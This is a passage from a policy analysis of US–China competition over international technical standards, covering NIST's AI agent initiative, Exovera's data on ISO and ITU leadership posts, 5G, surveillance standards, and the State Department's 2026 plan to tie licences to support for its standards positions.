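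This step comes closest of all the government's steps to a specific NSCAI recommendation. Like the Standardization Center that the commission proposed in 2020, the ASTM centre prepares Americans for committee work. It brings experts together to write early documents that can develop into standards, trains people, shares information and runs pilot projects with NIST. The main difference is that the commission wanted companies to fund its centre. In the newsletter, Agarwal described the award as part of carrying out the White House roadmap and did not connect it with the NSCAI.

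The centre opened in January 2025 and is now called ASCET. Nearly 200 people attended its first workshop that May (ASTM International, 2025). Its advisory board first met in December, and in January 2026 the centre published an online collection of roadmaps and standards on AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors (ASTM International, 2026). Its survey of existing AI standards, published in March 2026, recommended, among other things, better training in risk assessment and new benchmarks for whether a model's output is factual and trustworthy (ASTM International, 2026). The NSCAI had wanted standards of that sort in 2020. Slides from ASTM International (2026) show that the centre was still active in June.

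Those products are useful preparation and may help an American company find the right committee, but someone still has to draft the proposal and win the votes. The centre's budget is also small. Its $15 million comes to $3 million a year, while the NSCAI had wanted $11.3 million a year for AI standards alone. If the centre divides its money evenly among its four fields, AI gets $750,000 a year.

### Export controls in the committee room

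The American government itself created one obstacle to American influence on standards. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which means that American companies generally need a licence to pass controlled technology to it. Huawei's engineers sit on many of the same standards committees as American ones, and a lawyer could worry that explaining a technical proposal in a meeting counted as an export to Huawei. The safest course for Americans was to say nothing or not attend.

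The Commerce Department issued limited exemptions in 2020 and 2022, but the doubts persisted. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology reported in February 2024 that people in friendly countries had cited the unclear rules as a reason to exclude American interests from their own standards work. In July 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued another rule, which, according to Agarwal, made clear that American companies could help develop international standards without export controls hindering them.

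Agarwal praised the rule after the department issued it. The NSCAI had not asked for it in any of its four recommendations on standards in 2020, and SCSP's 2022 chapter had only the general aim of lowering barriers for researchers. The advisers came much closer to asking for it in their complaint five months before the rule, although that does not prove that the complaint prompted the department to act. The rule also shows a conflict between two tools that the NSCAI had listed together in its 2021 plan for foreign policy. Export controls limit what Americans may share with Chinese companies, while standards work requires them to share it.

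### The AI Action Plan and standards for agents

The second Trump administration used more of the language of competition. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that too many efforts in international bodies, including the ITU, had promoted burdensome regulation or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directed the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It also wanted to export American AI to friendly countries as a complete package of hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

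Both ideas are close to SCSP's. The export package resembles the technology bundles that SCSP wanted to offer swing states in 2022, and it addresses the weakness of the newsletter's proposal because the standards come with products. The plan also gave the State Department a leading role, as the NSCAI had wanted in 2021. But the administration worried at least as much about regulation as about China, and regulation had played little part in the NSCAI and SCSP's case on standards. "American values" is also narrower than the "democratic values" that the NSCAI had hoped would unite a coalition. European governments that regulate AI might find it hard to join on those terms.

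On 17 February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. An AI agent is a system that can plan and act for its user, such as by booking a trip or writing and running code. NIST warned that if people could not rely on agents, or agents could not work with one another, the market might fragment and fewer people would use them. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. It also aims to maintain American leadership on agents in international standards bodies and, according to its page on the initiative, to help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

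NIST was still working on agents in the autumn. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second of its articles on how an agent can prove who it is and what it may do. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September President Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments from November, comes from "CAISSI", which is evidently the same centre under a new name.

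The initiative closely follows the NSCAI's 2020 approach, with NIST coordinating and industry leading, but NIST has worked this way for decades. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, presents the initiative as an answer to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which had just released a series of models for agents. FDD described international technical bodies as "forums Chinese entities often dominate" but gave no figures, and one of these bodies, SC 42, has an American secretariat.

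The initiative's support for open-source protocols is a bigger departure from what the NSCAI and SCSP had proposed. A protocol is a set of rules for how an agent exchanges messages with other software. When an agent books a hotel room, for example, the hotel's system has to identify the agent's owner and check that the agent is allowed to spend the money. If most developers adopt the same free protocol for this, it becomes a de facto standard, and no group of eight countries can vote it down. The NSCAI and SCSP had concentrated on committees, where the United States has one vote like every other country, whereas in open-source work it benefits from being home to many of the leading AI companies.

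Chinese companies can use such a protocol too, and those that want foreign customers gain more from a common standard, even one written by Americans, than from a separate Chinese one. FDD noted that Alibaba had designed its latest products to work with Western agents.

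## Objections to the contest view, and the evidence on China's influence

The fullest criticism of the contest view comes from Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, they agreed that standards can bring a company royalties and a head start, that China is taking a larger part in writing them, and that nobody should trust the Chinese Communist Party in this area. But they did not accept that China was taking over. They thought Washington could do more harm to the international standards system than Beijing could, by withdrawing public money from standards bodies or banning Chinese participants. They reported that American and European standards experts believed shutting China out would probably destroy the system.

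They argue that the sponsors of an unfair standard must first get it through a committee that works by consensus, and then persuade companies to use it. When ISO's committee on shipping containers could not agree, it published several options and let the market choose. Many companies have stopped following ITU standards.

The second hurdle is sometimes lower than this suggests. As Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledged, a company can't easily abandon an agreed 5G standard, because its phones have to work with everyone else's equipment. They also described how China can gain from a standard that nobody abroad uses. China can take a domestic specification through the ITU, where the safeguards are weaker, and then impose it on foreign companies in the Chinese market as an "international" standard, which trade rules favour.

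The paper looked for evidence of manipulation in what 15 private American organisations, mostly industry associations, had told NIST in 2021. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said the problem existed. Standards professionals said privately that such cases were exceptions. The Wall Street Journal had reported one serious exception, in which Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings were under orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. The paper called its conclusion tentative, partly because companies with business in China may have kept quiet.

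Their policy proposals were closer to the NSCAI's than their criticism suggests. They too wanted public money for small companies, and they wanted governments to monitor standards bodies for abuse. They added proposals to fund civil society groups and to speed up visas for foreigners attending meetings in the United States.

### Posts, proposals and adopted standards

The NSCAI reported how fast China was gaining committee posts but not how many it held. Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study that Congress ordered NIST to commission, supplies many of the missing numbers. Exovera, which belongs to a defence contractor and sells intelligence analysis, had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

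Its analysts took membership lists from archived copies of the ITU's website, committee posts from ISO's published figures, and the names of supporters from the ITU's register of work in progress. Neither body publishes who wrote a finished standard, so for ISO the analysts pieced authorship together from Chinese news reports and a few committees' web pages. That method probably catches successes more often than failures, because Chinese participants announce their successes to claim credit and subsidies.

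| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ISO committee secretariats, December 2012 to July 2022 | 51 to 76 | 119 to 92 |
| Leaders of ISO working groups, 2012 to 2021 | 75 to 226 | 534 to 421 |
| Company and university members of the ITU, December 2012 to July 2022 | 16 to 106 | 114 to 118 |
| Share of submissions to ITU standards groups, 2012 to 2021 | 29 to 53 per cent | About 10 per cent throughout |

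The 73 per cent rise that the NSCAI reported at ISO amounts to a small share of the organisation's secretariats. Exovera quoted a similar figure, a 75 per cent rise from 2011 to 2019, and China held 79 secretariats at the end of 2019, so it must have started with about 45. A gain of about 34 is large, but ISO has more than 750 secretariats. By the end of 2020, two months after the commission published its figure, China's total had dropped to 66. By July 2022 it had recovered to 76, or 10 per cent of all secretariats, compared with 12 per cent for the United States. Sheehan and Feldgoise ranked China sixth in 2021, behind Germany, the United States, Britain, France and Japan. The study did not cover the IEC, where the commission had reported a rise of 67 per cent.

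The commission was right, though, that China was gaining influence. The American lead over China in ISO secretariats shrank from 68 to 16 in under ten years.

China's numbers are much higher at the ITU but harder to interpret. A submission can be a draft standard, a correction or a comment, and Exovera counted it as Chinese if it had at least one Chinese co-sponsor. Between 2017 and 2022 the ITU's standards arm worked on 2,766 items. Chinese organisations were named supporters of 646, which is 23 per cent of all items but 65 per cent of the 992 that had named supporters. The ITU formally refused only two items, although others lapsed or continued into the next period. With so few refusals, approval is weak evidence that other countries wanted a text.

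Subsidies help to explain the volume of Chinese proposals. In 2022 one Beijing district offered organisations up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,700, for helping to write an international standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise cited an estimate that keeping one engineer on international committees can cost a company more than $300,000 a year. The district's payment would hardly affect a company's decision to do that, but it could well prompt someone to submit a thin proposal. Standards experts have complained of many such proposals from China.

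China's role in AI standards varies greatly between standards bodies. Exovera found that Chinese editors worked on 11 of the 19 AI items under way at the ITU in 2022. In SC 42, they worked on 5 of 32 items, including one shared with an American editor. Three of those five were in the only working group that China led. The study concluded that China was not particularly influential on AI in ISO. Two years later, China still led only one of SC 42's five main working groups.

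A defender of the contest view can reply that some documents matter more than others, as Exovera itself argued. Chinese experts often write the vocabularies, roadmaps and reference architectures (general plans of how a system's parts fit together) on which later standards build. Huawei led the project that produced ISO and IEC's big data vocabulary, which SC 42 completed in 2019. China also proposed and led the first ISO/IEC study group on smart cities, which use sensors and data to manage services, and then held every leadership post in the working group that replaced it. Exovera also found that a centre overseen by China's Ministry of State Security had helped to lead work on testing quantum encryption equipment.

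This evidence justifies watching particular committees closely, but it does not show that the texts favour China. Exovera could not say what the Chinese participants had argued for, because so little of the record is public, and it gave no example of a definition that helped a Chinese company or hurt a foreign one.

Most of the industry experts whose views the study reviewed thought the rules of ISO and the IEC were strong enough to stop any one country from controlling either body. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought much the same, but the two findings are not independent, since both drew on comments American industry sent to NIST. USTelecom (2022), a trade association, also disputed that China was outflanking the United States. The companies making these arguments know the committees well, but they also want to keep running them without much interference from Washington.

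### Huawei and the 5G market

SCSP's newsletter made a stronger claim about 5G, that Chinese influence over its standards had let Huawei and ZTE dominate the world market. The timing counts against this, because Huawei overtook Sweden's Ericsson as the largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2012, and engineers did not finish the first full 5G standard until 2018.

Earlier generations of mobile networks also make the claim doubtful. According to the White House's *US Gov National Standards Strategy 2023* (2023), a proposal from the American chip designer Qualcomm became the basis of all 3G standards, and one from the Japanese phone operator NTT Docomo became LTE, the main 4G standard. Neither company came to dominate network equipment sales. Qualcomm benefited instead through chip sales and royalties. Patent-related licensing brought in more than a fifth of its revenue in 2018, according to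 the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021).

Chinese and American companies both shaped the 5G standards. Most of the detailed specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations in which companies do the technical work. In 2016 it chose Huawei's preferred error-correcting method for 5G's control signals and Qualcomm's preferred method for the data. At the ITU, China sent 374 submissions to one group working on 5G transport networks, and the United States sent 134. Yet Exovera found that 31 of the group's 70 items had American editors and 14 had Chinese editors.

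Influence over the standard probably helped Huawei somewhat. Its engineers knew early what the equipment would have to do, and its patents earn royalties. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, the North American partner in 3GPP, told NIST that Chinese companies were among the most active in several working groups and that a dominant presence "can certainly influence outcomes". But Ericsson and Nokia build to the same specifications, so price and state-backed loans probably do more to explain why buyers choose Huawei.

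### Cameras, networks and political values

The claim that standards carry political values is most plausible for surveillance. By 2019 ZTE, the Chinese camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. A surveillance standard can easily contain a political choice. For example, if a standard required every face record to include a field for ethnicity, any system that followed it could sort people by ethnicity, even if the police force that bought it never asked for the feature.

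The effects of the proposals are much harder to show. The ITU has approved standards on video surveillance, including 2015 requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance", but its approval is close to routine. It also removes editors' names from finished texts and restricts working papers to members. Information about how the standards are used is so scarce that Exovera recommended making extra funding for standards bodies conditional on publishing it. No public register links the proposals to cameras bought by any city or police force.

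Governments can buy surveillance technology without a standard. Exovera's study cited a 2020 report for a congressional commission that counted 398 exports of Chinese smart-city technology to 106 countries. Exovera saw a subtler danger in the ITU's performance indicators for smart cities, on which Chinese editors took the lead, because they could influence how much security and data-sharing people expect of a city. That is possible, since a mayor who wants a good score may install whatever the indicators reward, but the study did not quote an indicator that works this way.

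The best-documented attempt to change a network's politics, a set of proposals called "New IP", failed. Huawei, two state-owned operators and a Chinese ministry brought the proposals to the ITU in 2019, when its head, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese. They called for new protocols to carry internet traffic. Critics said New IP would split the internet into separate networks and move decisions from open engineering bodies to the ITU, where governments hold the votes. In December 2020 the responsible study group refused to take up any work on New IP and banned further discussion of it until March 2022.

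Exovera concluded that the United States and its partners can stop a dangerous proposal when they choose to. The episode also supports the contest view, because stopping the proposal took an organised effort.

American and allied officials and analysts have continued to argue that values are at stake in technology standards. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, accused China of promoting "authoritarian standards and values", as McGarry (2022) reported. The Strategist's *Biden's battle for technology standards*, from an Australian think tank, describes Chinese efforts as a threat to human rights and privacy "on a global scale" that has "met with some success". The German Marshall Fund (2026) argues that standards "embed societal values" in digital infrastructure and wants like-minded countries to respond to China together. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledged that values can enter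 standards indirectly through technical parameters, but there is little evidence on how often this has happened in standards that people use.

### Standards set by use

Much AI technology spreads before a standards committee can vote on it. In November 2024 the American company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a free set of rules for connecting an AI model to outside tools and data. Within months OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had adopted it. A formal standard often takes 18 months to three years, sometimes longer.

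In the mid-2000s China promoted its own alternatives to Wi-Fi and the DVD, but neither caught on internationally. Exovera nonetheless expected China to gain more consistently through exports than through standards committees, because it already supplies so much equipment to developing countries.

The evidence for lock-in is patchy. Sheehan and Feldgoise found that Chinese railway companies often require Chinese standards in the packages they offer abroad, which can leave buyers dependent on those companies for maintenance. But they found few documented cases of lock-in beyond a handful of railways. Chinese experts dismissed the many agreements to cooperate on standards, of the kind the NSCAI had counted, as having "no substance".

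China can also gain influence through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both released widely used ones. However, a model is not a standard, and a developer can replace it fairly easily if the software around it stays the same. DeepSeek designed its online service to accept requests in OpenAI's format, so its customers are also following an American convention. A company is more likely to become dependent on one family of models if it has spent months adapting its product to them.

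Models can carry political values much more directly than a standard on risk management can. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Anyone with the weights can retrain such a model, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in 2025, but many users will use it unchanged.

Some supporters of the contest view have moved in this direction. The first objective in SCSP's *Foreign Policy Memo* (2025) is to expand American-led technology platforms in competition with Chinese ones. A bill from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee includes a warning that partners who buy cheap digital technology from suppliers aligned with China drift away from American cybersecurity standards.

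The committees still have work that protocols can't do, because a regulator who wants proof that a company manages the risks of its AI needs a written standard to check against. Governments also remain interested, and CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists advancing AI standards among the aims they agreed at the ITU.

### Licences in return for support

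In January 2026 the US State Department published a plan for 2026 to 2030 that goes well beyond coordination and grants. Its aims include a "strong economic bloc of pro-American countries", as The Korea Times (2026) reported. In excerpts reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the department promised to stop supporting international organisations that act against American interests, and said it wanted more influence in those that matter to the United States, "particularly the standard-setting bodies".

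The State Department's strategic plan says the department expects partners that use American technology to prefer the standards the US government prefers, and that it "will make licenses contingent on support at fora like the International Telecommunications Union". Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who has long worked with standards organisations, drew attention to this unusual passage in *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change* (2026). In the recommendations described above, neither the NSCAI nor SCSP proposed using export controls to win support for standards.

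The department did not explain which licences it meant. Updegrove pointed out that the government does not generally own technology to license, and has no power over the patent licences that companies grant under a standards body's rules. That leaves export licences, which the Commerce Department usually handles. The outline of the U.S. Department of State's *Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2026-2030* (2026) supports this reading, because it places the condition beside monitoring export licences and promoting technology exports. Updegrove thought tying export controls to particular standards would be complex at best and perhaps unworkable.

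He objected more strongly to bringing coercion into a system built on consensus. If Washington makes support a condition of trade, China and Europe can do the same, and delegates would vote according to whose technology their country needs. The department also plans to create new forums that it can lead. Updegrove replied that the government can't make companies join them or make the market adopt what they produce. He had some hope that the language was "performative", written to match the president's style.

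The plan has serious arguments in its favour. The department believes that rivals already use international organisations against the United States, and that American deference has only helped them. Chinese companies attach Chinese standards to some of their railway deals, so bargaining would continue even if the United States refused to take part. A small country may care little which of two network standards the ITU approves but a great deal about getting advanced American chips, so Washington could win its support without either country giving up much.

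The threat would be hard to carry out. The ITU approves most standards by consensus, so there is often no vote to check, and it elects its leaders by secret ballot. Refusing a licence would also cost an American company a sale and might send the customer to Huawei, the opposite of what the department wants from its export policy.

Washington's more conventional method is to elect leaders and place experts in technical bodies, as the State Department's previous plan, for 2022 to 2026, called for. A 2026 bill would have the department's ambassador for cyberspace coordinate support for ITU candidates who favour American economic and security aims (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). An American campaign of this kind won the ITU's top post for Doreen Bogdan-Martin in 2022, with 139 of 172 votes.
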